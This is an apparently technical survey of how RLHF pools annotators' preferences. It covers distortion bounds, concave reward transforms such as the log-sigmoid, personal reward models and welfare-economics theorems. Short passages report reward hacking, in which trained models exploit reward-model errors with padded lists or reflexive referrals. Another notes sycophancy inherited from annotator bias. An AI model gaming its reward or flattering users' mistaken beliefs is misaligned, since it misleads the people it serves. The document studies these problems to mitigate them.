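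Pooled reward models have more distortion than the bound makes unavoidable. If training is free to choose the highest-scoring response, their distortion at this β is above the bound of 2.34 and at most its square, about 5.5. For large β, it is at least roughly β, twice the unavoidable amount. Collecting more comparisons from each person doesn't reduce the distortion, because the pooled fit ignores who made which choice.

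Ordinary RLHF also keeps the language model close to the original one, and with this constraint the distortion can grow exponentially with β. In an example from Gölz and colleagues, annotators mostly see comparisons with a response c that the original model almost never gives, so training effectively chooses between a and b. Suppose that 96% of people give a, b and c utilities of 0.22, 0 and 1, and 4% give them 0, 1 and 0. Then b beats c 4.9% of the time and a beats c 4.6% of the time, so b gets a higher score than a, even though a's average utility is 0.21 and b's is 0.04. This example depends on a large mismatch between the compared responses and those the original model gives. Gölz and colleagues leave open how large the distortion can get without one.

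Nash learning from human feedback achieves the best possible bound without using scores. It looks for a language model that no permitted alternative would beat in pooled comparisons. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends the method so that the same bound holds for each of several overlapping groups at once. In a test on people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person, the average distortion in the worst-served group was 1.08, against 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning. Both figures are small, which suggests that typical losses may be much milder than the worst case.

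Other recent work collects more information from each person. Aiyer and Shao prove that repeated comparisons by the same person on the same task can recover the ranking by average utility, and that the number of repeats needed grows only with the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest gap between averages. Their proof treats the repeats as independent, but a person who remembers the first answer may give it again. LM Arena, a public website for comparing chatbots, had fewer than three votes per user in the dataset they cite. In *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) instead prove that response times recover the average even if each anonymous person chooses only once, provided that the drift-diffusion model holds and everyone is equally cautious.

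### When pooling is harmless

Pooling causes no trouble if people share the same values and their choices differ only because of random slips. It can also work when people's values differ, if they disagree equally about everything. In Kallus's model, the noise can represent individual departures from a mean reward. If those departures have the same distribution for every pair, the pooled choices follow a single link, and his uniqueness result applies to the mean rewards. Siththaranjan and colleagues similarly prove that, apart from some unusual distributions, a pooled Bradley–Terry model ranks responses by average utility if the departures are independent and identically distributed across responses.

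Annotators are probably less divided over arithmetic than over politics, but the error from pooling their choices may still be small. Echenique and colleagues examined 13,793 choices by 98 people between a smaller reward today and a larger one later. They estimated how much weight people give to money and to delay, and compared the estimate from the pooled choices with the average of the 98 individual estimates. Plotted as directions on a graph, the two differed by 6 to 7 degrees. Using response times reduced the difference to about 4 degrees.

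Brodkey and colleagues prove that the loss also nearly vanishes when a group's members share a favourite response, if the language model is allowed to give it. Their proof is for the Nash method, but by the Borda result a pooled reward model gives its top score to a response that everyone likes best too, because no other response has a higher win rate against any rival.

Pooling also can't remove a bias that people share. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) point out in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that if annotators tend to favour responses that agree with a user's mistaken belief, the score will favour agreement too.

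### Why a concave transform can't protect the minority

A concave transform g receives only the pooled score r. If two populations make the same choices, they have the same r and therefore the same g(r), even if the minority loses a little in one and a great deal in the other. Halpern and colleagues give the example of a 50–50 vote, which results both when everyone is indifferent between two responses and when half the people strongly prefer each one.

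When people are perfectly consistent, g responds to the size of majorities. Suppose that each prompt has a reference response with a score of zero. One language model always gives a response that 75% of people prefer to the reference, which scores 1.10. On half the prompts, another model gives a response that 90% prefer, which scores 2.20, and on the other half it gives the reference. Both models have an average raw score of 1.10, but any strictly concave g gives the first model a higher average. With the square root, the averages are 1.05 and 0.74.

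But under the first model, the same quarter of people might lose on every prompt, while under the second nobody would lose on more than half. In that case, if all the losses are the same size, using the transform means choosing the model that is worse for the worst-off person. The transform evens out scores across prompts, and the scores don't show how gains and losses are distributed across people.

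Protecting the worst-off requires data that keep some information about individuals, such as a separate score for each person. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026) proves that in a model where utility is a weighted sum of features, one comparison per person can't support objectives that account for inequality. Two comparisons per person, or one graded comparison, are enough to recover the whole distribution of people's weights.

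Siththaranjan and colleagues try to recover some of the missing information from pooled labels alone by learning a distribution of scores for each response. They used a dataset in which some annotators judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. An ordinary reward model preferred the harmful response to the safe one on 25% of prompts designed to trick a chatbot. Ranking responses by the 1% quantile of the learned distribution cut this to 13% in the better version, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%. Ranking by this quantile penalizes responses that someone may strongly dislike, but it doesn't track individuals, because the lowest scores for two responses may come from different people.

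## What does a concave transform do to the scores of one reward model?

Wang and colleagues asked which function of the reward score to maximize in training. They did not design their transform, g(r) = log(1 / (1 + exp(−r))), to protect minorities. Every increasing function ranks the responses in the same order, so the choice wouldn't matter if training only picked the top response. It matters because developers also penalize the language model for drifting from the original one.

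Write π₀(y) for the probability that the original model gives response y to a prompt, and π(y) for the new model's probability. Let u(y) be either the raw score or a transform of it. Training maximizes

Σ π(y) · [u(y) − γ · log(π(y)/π₀(y))], summed over all responses y.

The average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the new model's responses is the KL divergence, a measure of how far the new model has moved. The KL coefficient γ sets the price of moving. The best possible model is

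π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(u(y)/γ) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. To check this, solve the formula for u(y) and substitute the result into the objective. The objective becomes γ·log Z minus γ times the KL divergence of π from π*, which is zero when the two models are the same and positive otherwise.

Training therefore turns differences in u into probability ratios. With raw scores and γ = 1, it multiplies each response's original probability by its worth. If the original model gives the wine-stain answers A, B and D equally often, the trained model gives them 75%, 19% and 6% of the time.

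### Sampling a good response

Wang and colleagues propose a different goal. The new model should give the responses that the original model would give if we kept only its good ones. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a response y is then proportional to

π₀(y) · P(good | y).

For π* to match this with γ = 1, exp(u(y)) must equal P(good | y), so u(y) = log P(good | y). A smaller γ raises the probability to the power 1/γ. With γ = 0.1, for example, a response's weight is its chance of passing ten independent judgments.

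If annotators had labelled single responses as good or bad, a reward model could learn P(good | y) directly. Comparisons contain no such standard, so Wang and colleagues call a response good if it beats a chosen reference response to the same prompt. The Bradley–Terry model gives the probability of that, and

u(y) = log(1 / (1 + exp(−(r(y) − r_ref)))),

where r_ref is the score of the reference response. Subtracting r_ref cancels the arbitrary constant C(x) for each prompt, which would otherwise affect the result. A different assumption about the noise would give a different function. With D as the reference, answers A, B and D are good with probabilities of 12/13, 3/4 and 1/2, and the new model gives them 42%, 35% and 23% of the time.

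The transform makes the most difference among excellent responses. Suppose one response beats the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9%. Training on raw scores with γ = 1 multiplies the second response's probability relative to the first by about 10. Training on transformed scores multiplies it by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.01. With γ = 0.1, the factors are about 11 billion for raw scores and 1.09 for transformed scores.

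The same reasoning applies to combining two reward models, such as one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. Suppose one response beats the reference 90% of the time on each property, while another wins 45% of the time on helpfulness and 99% on harmlessness. Their raw scores have the same total. Adding the transformed scores favors the balanced response, because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, and the products are 0.81 and 0.4455, a ratio of about 1.8. Each product is the probability that the response is good on both properties only if the two judgments are independent, given the prompt and the response. That assumption makes little difference here, because the ratio would be between 1.78 and 2.05 under any other dependence between the judgments.

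### Choosing the reference

An extra point of score raises u by roughly the probability that the reference would still win. Four points below the reference this slope is 0.98, at the reference it is 0.5, and four points above it is 0.02. The function is thus nearly a straight line for poor responses and nearly flat for excellent ones, and the reference determines which responses count as poor. For the wine-stain answers with γ = 1, the choice has these effects:

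| Reference | A | B | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five points below D | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| D | 42% | 35% | 23% |
| A | 64% | 26% | 10% |
| Ten points above D | 75% | 19% | 6% |
| None (raw scores) | 75% | 19% | 6% |

A very weak reference leaves the original model almost unchanged, and a very strong one has the same effect as training on raw scores. Wang and colleagues recommend a reference that is good but achievable for the model. For helpfulness, they used the 85th percentile of the original model's scores on each prompt, estimated from 64 sampled responses. For harmlessness, they used variations on "I can't answer that", since a refusal is harmless enough.

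They also tested the two parts of the transform separately. Subtracting the reference score without the log-sigmoid changed nothing, as the formula for π* predicts, because a constant for each prompt cancels when dividing by Z. Applying the log-sigmoid with a reference of zero for every prompt gave worse results than raw scores.

### The unit and the KL coefficient

A developer who trains on raw scores can ignore their unit. Doubling every score and doubling γ leaves exp(r/γ) unchanged, so a search over values of γ finds the same language models in any unit. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) extends this to the whole set of models that training can reach as γ varies, which is the same for proportional linear utilities but generally differs for utilities that agree only on the order of responses.

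Rescaling before a nonlinear transform is different because it can change the ratio between score differences. With D as the reference, the transformed score rises by 0.41 from D to B and by 0.21 from B to A. If we double the raw scores first, these increases become 0.59 and 0.10. γ divides both increases by the same number, so changing γ cannot restore the original ratio.

If we replace the annotators with more careful ones who have the same values but half the noise, the scores double. The transform then gives the step from B to A much less weight relative to the step from D to B. This is correct if we want the model to beat the reference reliably, because B now beats D 90% of the time and leaves little room for improvement, but it is an error if the transform is supposed to describe how much people gain from better answers, because those gains are the same as before.

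Some training methods remove the unit of the scores. DeepSeek's GRPO algorithm samples a group of responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's mean score and divides by its standard deviation. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, point out that shifting or rescaling the scores then has no effect, even with γ fixed. In groups of two, the better response always gets +1 and the worse one −1, so no increasing transform has an effect either. In larger groups, the spacing between scores still matters. If a group consists of A, B and D, B's normalized score is −0.09 with raw scores and 0.26 after the transform, so training goes from slightly discouraging B to encouraging it.

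### The 2024 experiment

Wang and colleagues tested the transform on two sets of comparisons from Anthropic, 44,000 about helpfulness and 42,000 about harmlessness. They used half of each set to train a small reward model based on Google's T5, and the other half to train a small version of Google's PaLM 2 with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. They repeated the PPO training with many values of γ.

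The results were evaluated with two other models, a larger T5 reward model trained on the same comparisons and a bigger PaLM 2 that picked the better response. In both evaluations, training on transformed scores did better than training on raw scores at every KL divergence from the original model. It produced fewer responses with very low or very high scores. Training on raw scores also led models to pick up patterns that the reward model scored highly, such as formatting answers as lists or telling people to consult a doctor or therapist. These patterns were much less common with the transform.

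Comparing models at equal KL divergence was important because the transform also strengthens the KL penalty relative to the reward. Once a response easily beats the reference, the model gains almost no reward by drifting further. To cover a similar range of KL divergence on helpfulness, the penalty coefficient γ ran from 0.09 to 0.29 with raw scores and from 0.02 to 0.14 after the transform. A comparison at equal γ would have mixed the effect of the function's shape with the effect of the penalty's strength.

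The researchers counted a response as a success if it exceeded the original model's median on both helpfulness and harmlessness. By this measure, the sum of transformed scores did better than the best weighted sum of raw scores. It also did better when they sampled up to 191 responses from the original model and kept the one with the highest combined score. That procedure leaves little opportunity to exploit the reward model, so the improvement there probably came from requiring both properties at once.

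The results show that the transform helped, but not why. Wang and colleagues describe it as the log of a probability, as a correction for diminishing returns, and as protection against errors in the reward model. One of these descriptions can be true without the others, and later work supports them to different degrees.

### The log of a probability

The derivation contains no premise about how much anyone benefits from a better answer. The function flattens out because a probability can't exceed one.

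*InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2024) replaces the reference response with a random response from the original model. Its calibrated reward c(y) is the share of the original model's responses that score below y, with ties counting half. Applying any increasing function to the scores leaves c(y) unchanged, because c(y) depends only on their order, not on their unit or spacing. If the original model gives A, B and D equally often, their calibrated rewards are 0.83, 0.50 and 0.17, however far apart their scores are.

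Taking the logarithm of c(y) also has a concrete meaning. Suppose we draw N responses from the original model and keep the best. With so many possible responses that ties are negligible, the probability of ending up with y is

N · π₀(y) · c(y)^(N−1).

This is the formula for π* with u(y) = log c(y) and γ = 1/(N − 1), so a concave function of c reproduces an ordinary sampling procedure.

The best curvature depends on how people will use the model. Balashankar and colleagues consider a user who samples four responses and keeps the best, and an attacker who samples four and keeps the most harmful. In their calculations, the convex function exp(10c) works almost as well for the user as the best function they found, and the concave function −exp(−10c) works almost as well as the best for defending against the attacker. In experiments with PaLM 2, such functions improved win rates by up to 8% for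 summaries and 5% for harmlessness. In their theory, the best function for a given sampling procedure and γ is the same for every reward model, so its curvature doesn't depend on what the annotators value.

When γ is small, the curvature of a function of c hardly matters. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025) prove in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* that all smooth, strictly increasing functions of c with a positive slope at c = 1 lead to nearly the same language model, once γ is adjusted for that slope. This is because a small γ concentrates the new model on the top responses, where c is close to 1, and a smooth curve is almost straight over such a short range. With γ = 0.1, the best model draws 63% of its responses from the original model's top tenth if u = c, and 69% if u = log c. With γ = 0.01, the shares from the top hundredth are 63.2% and 63.8%.

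The slope of Wang and colleagues' function at the best available response differs between prompts, because that response may barely beat the reference on one prompt and beat it by five points on another. A single γ can't adjust for both, so the transform moves the model less on prompts where the model already does well. This may explain why the transform's effects remained visible in their experiment even with small values of γ.

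### Diminishing returns

Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, take diminishing returns as their starting point. They compare a reward to bread. A starving person gains a great deal from a slice, and someone with a full larder gains almost nothing. Economists often describe such preferences with a family of utility functions that includes the logarithm. After a search over settings, Maura-Rivero and colleagues chose

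g(r) = log(1 + r) for r above 0, and g(r) = 2r for r below 0.

They applied this function only to the harmlessness score, added the raw helpfulness score, and trained Gemma 2B, a small Google model, on the result. A larger Gemma model compared its answers with those of a model trained on the sum of the two raw scores. Excluding ties, the model trained with the transformed score won 75% of comparisons on harmlessness and 52% on helpfulness.

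Most of the benefit came from the double penalty below zero, not from the logarithm above zero, which represents diminishing returns. When the researchers replaced the logarithm with a straight line, harmlessness fell slightly and helpfulness rose slightly. When they kept the logarithm but removed the double penalty, helpfulness dropped sharply because the model began to avoid answering questions. The analogy with bread also requires a true zero, such as an empty larder. A Bradley–Terry score of zero doesn't mean that there is none of something, and this function uses the same zero for every prompt.

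Wang and colleagues avoid the problem with the zero by using a reference, but how often a response beats the reference doesn't measure how much better it is. They argue that if the reference is already good, a person would see little difference between a response that beats it 99% of the time and one that beats it 99.9% of the time. This argument can fail, as in the earlier example of a text with a spelling error and dangerous medical advice. If the uncorrected text is the reference, the spelling correction wins 99% of the time and the medical correction 99.99%. With γ = 1, training on the transformed scores therefore favours the medical correction by a factor of only 1.01, although annotators choose it over the spelling correction 99% of the time. The factor would be 1.98 if the spelling-corrected text were the reference. The returns diminish because the reference is easy to beat, even though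 people may still care a great deal about further improvements.

### Protection against an unreliable score

A reward model is most likely to be wrong about responses unlike those in its training data, and training a language model on its scores pushes the language model towards responses that score highly by mistake. Developers call this reward hacking. Applying a function that levels off to the scores weakens the push towards extreme scores.

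Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, compared several such functions. Their own method replaces log P(good | y) with the probability itself, 1/(1 + exp(−(r − r_ref))), averaged over ten reference responses from the original model. They trained Gemma2-2B with PPO on one pass through a public dataset, then had another language model compare the results with the starting model on a standard set of prompts. These are the win rates, adjusted for length:

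| Reward used in training | Win rate against the starting model |
|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.1% |
| Log-sigmoid, 85th-percentile reference | 47.6% |
| Straight-line rescaling by the lowest and highest scores so far | 67.0% |
| Sigmoid, averaged over ten references | 70.8% |

Training on raw scores made the model much worse. Applying the log-sigmoid prevented most of that decline but still left the model slightly worse than before training. This is a weaker result than Wang and colleagues obtained.

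The table offers little evidence that concavity itself helps. The straight-line rescaling did almost as well as the sigmoid, and it has no curvature at any given moment, although its slope changes as new extremes appear. All four runs used the same KL coefficient, 0.005, so shrinking the rewards also made the penalty for drift larger relative to the reward. Fu and colleagues found that raising the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 with raw scores also improved the win rate.

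The sigmoid is convex below the reference. Raising a response from four points below the reference to three adds 0.03 to the sigmoid and 0.97 to the log-sigmoid. Raising one from half a point below to half a point above adds 0.24 to the sigmoid and 0.50 to the log-sigmoid. The sigmoid, the most successful function in the table, therefore gives very little weight to improving the worst responses, whereas diminishing returns would give those improvements the most weight.

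Fu and colleagues attribute much of the sigmoid's benefit to the critic, a second network in PPO that predicts future rewards and learns poorly when they are very large. The benefit was smaller with GRPO, which has no critic and already rescales the scores within each group. They also note that the sigmoid mainly kept the model from deteriorating after its best point in training, and did little to improve that best point. Developers therefore didn't have to time the end of training exactly.

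Flattening the scores can't move an excellent answer above a padded one that the reward model ranks higher. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Chasing the Tail* that errors among the highest-scoring responses cause most of the harm, because π* gives those responses exponentially more weight. In their model, optimizing a score that ranks the top 10% of responses correctly soon brings the win rate close to the best achievable as the KL divergence grows, even if the score misjudges the rest.

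Their remedy is to distinguish better among the best responses. They had a language model compare excellent responses and turn the differences into grading criteria. On health questions, using four varied pairs of excellent responses for each prompt raised the trained model's win rate against a stronger model from 21.7% to 34.4%. A transform that flattens the top scores would make training less sensitive to these distinctions, which is useful only while those scores are unreliable.

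A more precise safeguard would penalize a response according to how uncertain its score is. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive such a penalty by treating the score as a random quantity, which a developer can estimate by training several reward models and looking at how much they disagree. They replace the score with

−γ · log E[exp(−r/γ)],

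where E is the average over the possible values of r. If those values follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s, the result is μ − s²/(2γ). This method also uses a concave function, −exp(−r/γ), but averages it over the possible scores of a single response. Suppose two responses have a mean score of 2, and the reward models disagree with a standard deviation of 0.1 about one and 1 about the other. With γ = 0.5, their adjusted scores are 1.99 and 1. A transform of the mean score alone would treat the two responses identically.

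## What does the transform mean when each person has a separate score?

Suppose developers fit a personal score r_i(y) to the choices of each person i, and then look for the response y with the highest value of

Σ g(r_i(y)), summed over all people i.

With a concave g, this sum can depend on how gains and losses are distributed among people, which a transform of a pooled score can't do. But a low score shows that someone is badly off only if we can compare scores between people, and each person's choices don't determine the zero or the unit of that person's scores.

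Few people label enough pairs to train a reward model on their choices alone. In *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) therefore train one network on everyone's choices to turn a response into a short list of features, and fit separate weights on those features for each person. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes a similar method, LoRe, in which a few comparisons are enough to fit a new person's weights. Sharing the features reduces the number of labels needed from each person, but it doesn't give different people's scores a common zero or unit.

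### Personal levels act as weights

Let c_i be the free constant in person i's scores for a prompt. In a plain sum of scores, these constants add the same total to every response, so they don't affect the ranking.

The exponential function g(r) = −exp(−αr), with α above zero, is less robust. A personal constant turns each term into

−exp(−α(r_i + c_i)) = exp(−αc_i) · (−exp(−αr_i)).

If everyone has the same constant, the factor exp(−αc_i) is the same for everyone and the ranking doesn't change. If the constants differ, the factor weights people differently. With α = 1, adding one point to all of a person's scores cuts that person's weight to 37% of what it was.

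Suppose response A scores 0 for the first person and 2 for the second, and response B scores 1 for the first and 0.5 for the second. With α = 1, the response with the lower total of exp(−r) across the two people is better.

| Version | Scores for A | Scores for B | Plain sum, A and B | Total of exp(−r), A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0, 2 | 1, 0.5 | 2 and 1.5 | 1.14 and 0.97 |
| 3 added for both people | 3, 5 | 4, 3.5 | 8 and 7.5 | 0.057 and 0.049 |
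| 3 added for person 1 only | 3, 2 | 4, 0.5 | 5 and 4.5 | 0.19 and 0.62 |

The plain sum favours A in every row. The exponential form favours B until we raise only person 1's scores, and then it favours A. In all three rows, person 1 picks B 73% of the time and person 2 picks A 82% of the time, so we couldn't use labels to work out which row is right. Adding 0.3 to person 1's scores would have been enough to reverse the result. The constants can also differ between prompts, so a person might count heavily in questions about tax and hardly at all in questions about wine stains.

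With most concave functions, the ranking can change even when everyone's scores shift by the same amount. In the wine-stain example, subtracting 10 from every score reversed the ranking under the log-sigmoid function of Wang and colleagues. For the ranking to stay the same under every common shift, a smooth g has to satisfy g(r + c) = a·g(r) + b for every c, where a and b may depend on c but not on r, and only straight lines and exponentials satisfy this.

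A developer could remove the constants by setting everyone's score for a reference response to zero. With A as the reference, B's scores become 1 and −1.5, and the totals of exp(−r) are 2 for A and 4.85 for B. With B as the reference, they are 2.94 for A and 2 for B. The lower total is better, so each response is preferred when it is the reference. This happens because the convention puts both people at the same level under the reference response, so a response that helps one and hurts the other looks like a move away from equality.

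### Free levels lead to the plain sum

Welfare economists have studied the same problem with utilities in place of scores. d'Aspremont and Gevers (1977), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, consider a planner who must rank at least three options, whatever utilities people turn out to have. They impose four conditions:

- The ranking of two options depends only on people's utilities for those two.
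- If nobody is worse off under one option and somebody is better off, the planner prefers it.
- Exchanging utility functions between people doesn't change the ranking.
- Adding a separate constant to each person's utilities, or multiplying everyone's by the same positive number, doesn't change the ranking either.

The fourth condition means that the planner can compare people's gains in utility but not their levels of utility. D'Aspremont and Gevers prove that ranking options by the sum of utilities is the only rule that satisfies all four conditions.

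A two-person example shows why. Suppose one option has utilities (0, 2) and another has (1, 1). Subtracting 1 from both of person 2's utilities gives (0, 1) and (1, 0), which are the same numbers with the people swapped, so these options must tie. Shifting one person's utilities can't change the ranking, so (0, 2) and (1, 1) must tie as well. Response B, at (1, 0.5), is worse than (1, 1) for person 2 and no better for person 1. So A, at (0, 2), must beat B, which is also how the plain sum ranks them. The general proof repeats the subtracting and reordering until both options have zero utility for everyone.

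The proof assumes comparable units when it exchanges people, since treating (0, 1) and (1, 0) as equally good means that a point is worth the same to each person. It never rescales anyone's utilities. If each person's unit could be set independently, as the level can, the first two conditions would leave only dictatorship, in which the planner follows one person's preferences. This is Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, which d'Aspremont and Gevers use as their starting point.

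The theorem doesn't show that inequality is unimportant. d'Aspremont and Gevers observe that the invariance condition already ensures that the sum doesn't depend on how utility is distributed, because a planner who can't compare levels can't tell who is worse off. Maskin, in *A Theorem on Utilitarianism*, calls their informational basis "somewhat arbitrary" and derives a similar result with both levels and units comparable. For personal reward scores, the assumption that levels can't be compared isn't arbitrary, because pairwise comparisons don't determine the levels.

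Other data, such as ratings, might supply the levels, but people use rating scales differently. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) reports that in an aesthetic judgment task with scores from 1 to 5, annotators' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and the share of their scores that were 1 or 5 ranged from 10% to 81%. A low rating could therefore come from a harsh rater or from someone who was poorly served.

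Another option is to give up the first condition. Nash's bargaining solution, which Park and colleagues discuss as an alternative to their own rule, measures each person's score from the worst response on offer and multiplies the results. Multiplying is equivalent to adding logarithms, so this is a concave transform. Its choice stays the same if each person's scores are given a different zero or unit. But it makes the choice between A and B depend on responses that nobody would pick. If the worst response C scores −1 for person 1 and 0 for person 2, A's product is 1 × 2 = 2 and B's is 2 × 0.5 = 1, so A wins. If person 2 dislikes C more and gives it −3, the products are 1 × 5 = 5 and 2 × 3.5 = 7, so B wins.

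### The exponential rule of Park and colleagues

Park and colleagues propose the exponential form for combining personal reward models. Their combined score, written with the α used here, is

−(1/α) · log(average of exp(−αr_i)).

As α approaches zero, the rule's result approaches the average score, and as α grows, it approaches the lowest personal score. They defend the rule with six axioms from welfare economics. One of these, a transfer principle, favours evening out two people's scores while keeping their total the same. It rules out the negative values of α that Park and colleagues also allow, because those values favour spreading the scores apart.

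Another axiom, translation independence, requires that the ranking of two score vectors stay the same when the same vector c is added to both. Park and colleagues let c be any list of numbers, one for each person, but their rule satisfies the axiom only if all the numbers are equal, as the last row of the table shows. By the argument of d'Aspremont and Gevers, the axiom as printed would leave the plain sum as the only permitted rule. The transfers that the transfer principle is supposed to favour don't change the plain sum.

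They also treat the rule with and without the outer logarithm as equivalent because the logarithm is increasing. That is correct if training picks the best response to each prompt, but the logarithm matters if training penalizes drifting from the original model. If everyone's scores for a prompt rise by c, the combined score rises by c for every response and the trained model doesn't change. Without the logarithm, the same shift multiplies every difference between responses' combined scores by exp(−αc), so training moves the model less on that prompt.

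Park and colleagues then connect their rule to a different kind of feedback, in which each person states a probability for every answer instead of choosing one. For positive α, their pooling formula gives an answer a probability proportional to

(Σ P_i(y)^(−α))^(−1/α),

where P_i(y) is the probability that person i states. They prove that this gives the same result as combining the rewards first, provided that stated probabilities are proportional to worth and that people share "a common lower bound" on their rewards.

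A shared bound isn't enough. If S_i is the sum of person i's worths over all the answers, then P_i(y) = exp(r_i(y))/S_i, and

P_i(y)^(−α) = S_i^α · exp(−αr_i(y)).

So pooling gives each person a weight of S_i^α, and the two methods agree in general only if S_i is the same for everyone. The proof gets this agreement by setting a personal constant equal for all people, this time on the basis of a common upper bound. In the running example, the worths sum to 3.7 for person 1 and 9.0 for person 2. With α = 1, combining the scores first gives A a 46% share and B 54%, while pooling the probabilities gives A 58%. If we shift person 2's scores so that both people's lowest score is zero, the sums still differ, at 3.7 and 5.5.

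Opinion pooling does have the advantage that personal constants cancel, because adding c_i to person i's scores multiplies the top and bottom of P_i by the same factor. In effect, it fixes each person's level by making their worths sum to one, so the level depends on which answers are in the set. If we add a third answer that scores 3 for person 1 and −2 for person 2, B overtakes A in the pooled result, even though neither person's scores for A and B have changed.

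### The more consistent judge counts for more

The plain sum is safe from personal shifts but not from personal units. A Bradley–Terry score is value divided by noise, so if s_i is the scale of person i's noise, the sum of scores is, apart from a constant,

Σ u_i(y)/s_i.

Suppose A is better than B by 1 unit of value for person 1, and B is better than A by 1 unit for person 2. Adding up their values gives a tie. But person 1 has a noise scale of 0.5 and picks A 88% of the time, while person 2 has a noise scale of 2 and picks B only 62% of the time. Their score gaps are therefore 2 and 0.5, and the sum of scores favours A by 1.5. Person 2's stake would have to be four times as large as person 1's for the scores to tie.

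With a concave transform, the imbalance also depends on the direction of the change. If both people start from a score of zero and g(r) = −exp(−r), a gain of 1 unit of value counts 2.2 times as much for person 1 as for person 2, and a loss of 1 unit counts 9.8 times as much. The transform bends more sharply for person 1, the consistent judge, because their score moves four times as far for the same change in value.

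More labels can't correct this, because the two people would make the same choices if they had equal noise and person 1 cared four times as much.

Some models estimate how reliable each annotator is. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) describes Bradley–Terry models in which the log odds that annotator k prefers one item to another are α_k times the difference in score, where α_k measures how far to trust that annotator. α_k can be estimated because everyone shares the same scores, but a person with opposite tastes then gets a negative α_k, just as a saboteur would. If each person has their own scores, choices depend only on the product of α_k and the score difference, so the two can't be estimated separately. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) gives each annotator a personal utility function but assumes that the Gumbel noise has the same scale for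 everyone, and this assumption makes the units comparable.

In the model of Park and colleagues, the unit corresponds to the length of a person's weight vector. Two people who care about the same features in the same proportions, but differ in consistency, have vectors that point in the same direction and differ in length. A developer could rescale the vectors to equal length, or stretch each person's scores to run from 0 to 1. Either step removes differences in noise, but also real differences in how much people care, so someone with mild opinions about everything gets as much influence as someone whose safety depends on the answer.

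### How much do annotators differ?

We can roughly estimate the size of the noise by asking people the same question twice. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how language models should use what they remember about a user, had ten participants repeat their judgments after three days without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. If people chose the response they usually prefer with the same probability p in every comparison, their two answers would agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², so 68% agreement corresponds to p = 80%, or a score lead of 1.39.

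Agreement was 59% (17 of 29) in comparisons where the participant had originally called one response only slightly better, and 74% in the other 46. By the same formula, those rates correspond to leads of about 0.9 and 1.7. So people were more consistent where they reported stronger preferences, as the random-utility reading of scores requires, although with so few comparisons the gap could partly be chance.

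These figures combine all ten people, and seven or eight repeats per person are too few to estimate the individual differences that determine the weights. Those differences wouldn't have to be large to matter. On pairs with equal stakes, someone who repeats 80% of their choices has score gaps 2.1 times as large as those of someone who repeats 60%.

Evidence on individuals is less direct. In the aesthetic task, annotators' pairwise rankings correlated with the consensus at 0.78 to 0.92, and annotators declared ties in 0% to 26% of their comparisons. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* also finds that people who declared more ties agreed less with the consensus. Their lower agreement could mean they were worse at telling items apart, but a person with unusual and perfectly stable tastes would disagree with the consensus too.

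*Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) recorded how people read responses before choosing. Annotators who agreed with each other re-read more often, while those who disagreed went back and forth between the two responses more often. If these habits also affect how reliably a person repeats a choice, part of the noise comes from how carefully people read, which has little to do with how much is at stake for them.

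### Should a noticeable difference count the same for everyone?

Perhaps developers shouldn't try to remove the weights. Edgeworth wanted just perceptible increments of pleasure to count equally for everyone. A modern version uses the just noticeable difference, usually defined as the smallest difference a person identifies correctly 75% of the time. With logistic noise, a person reaches 75% when the difference in value is s_i·log 3. In Bradley–Terry scores, that difference is 1.10 points for everybody. Adding up personal scores is therefore the same as counting just noticeable differences and multiplying by 1.10.

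Argenziano and Gilboa (2018) argue in *Perception-Theoretic Foundations of Weighted Utilitarianism* that this count matches common moral intuitions. For example, a wheelchair user should get the reserved parking space because they notice every extra step between the car park and the office, and a healthy colleague doesn't. Argenziano and Gilboa need to compare only differences in happiness, not anyone's absolute level.

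The model starts from Luce's observation that people can't taste one extra grain of sugar in coffee but can taste a spoonful. Person i prefers x to y only if u_i(x) − u_i(y) exceeds a threshold δ_i, and society has its own threshold. Under the central axiom, Consistency, when only one person's goods change, society prefers the change if and only if that person does.

Raising any one person's utility by exactly one threshold therefore raises society's by exactly one threshold, whatever the others' utilities are. Repeating this step for each person gives a sum of utilities in which person i's utility is weighted by 1/δ_i. The result is exact for options that differ by whole numbers of thresholds. Between those points, society's utility need only be continuous and increasing.

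A concave transform of the scores violates Consistency because one just noticeable difference adds different amounts to the social total depending on where the person starts, and no single threshold for society could match them all. With g(r) = −exp(−r), it adds 0.67 if the person starts at zero, but only 0.07 if the person starts two such differences higher.

*Bentham or Bergson?* (Ng, 1975) gives an older derivation from a majority axiom. Roughly, if at least half of the people prefer x to y and nobody prefers y to x, then x is better for society. With two people, x is then better even if one gains just over a noticeable amount and the other loses just under a noticeable amount, because the second person doesn't notice the loss. The same holds with their roles exchanged, so a noticeable difference must count the same for both people.

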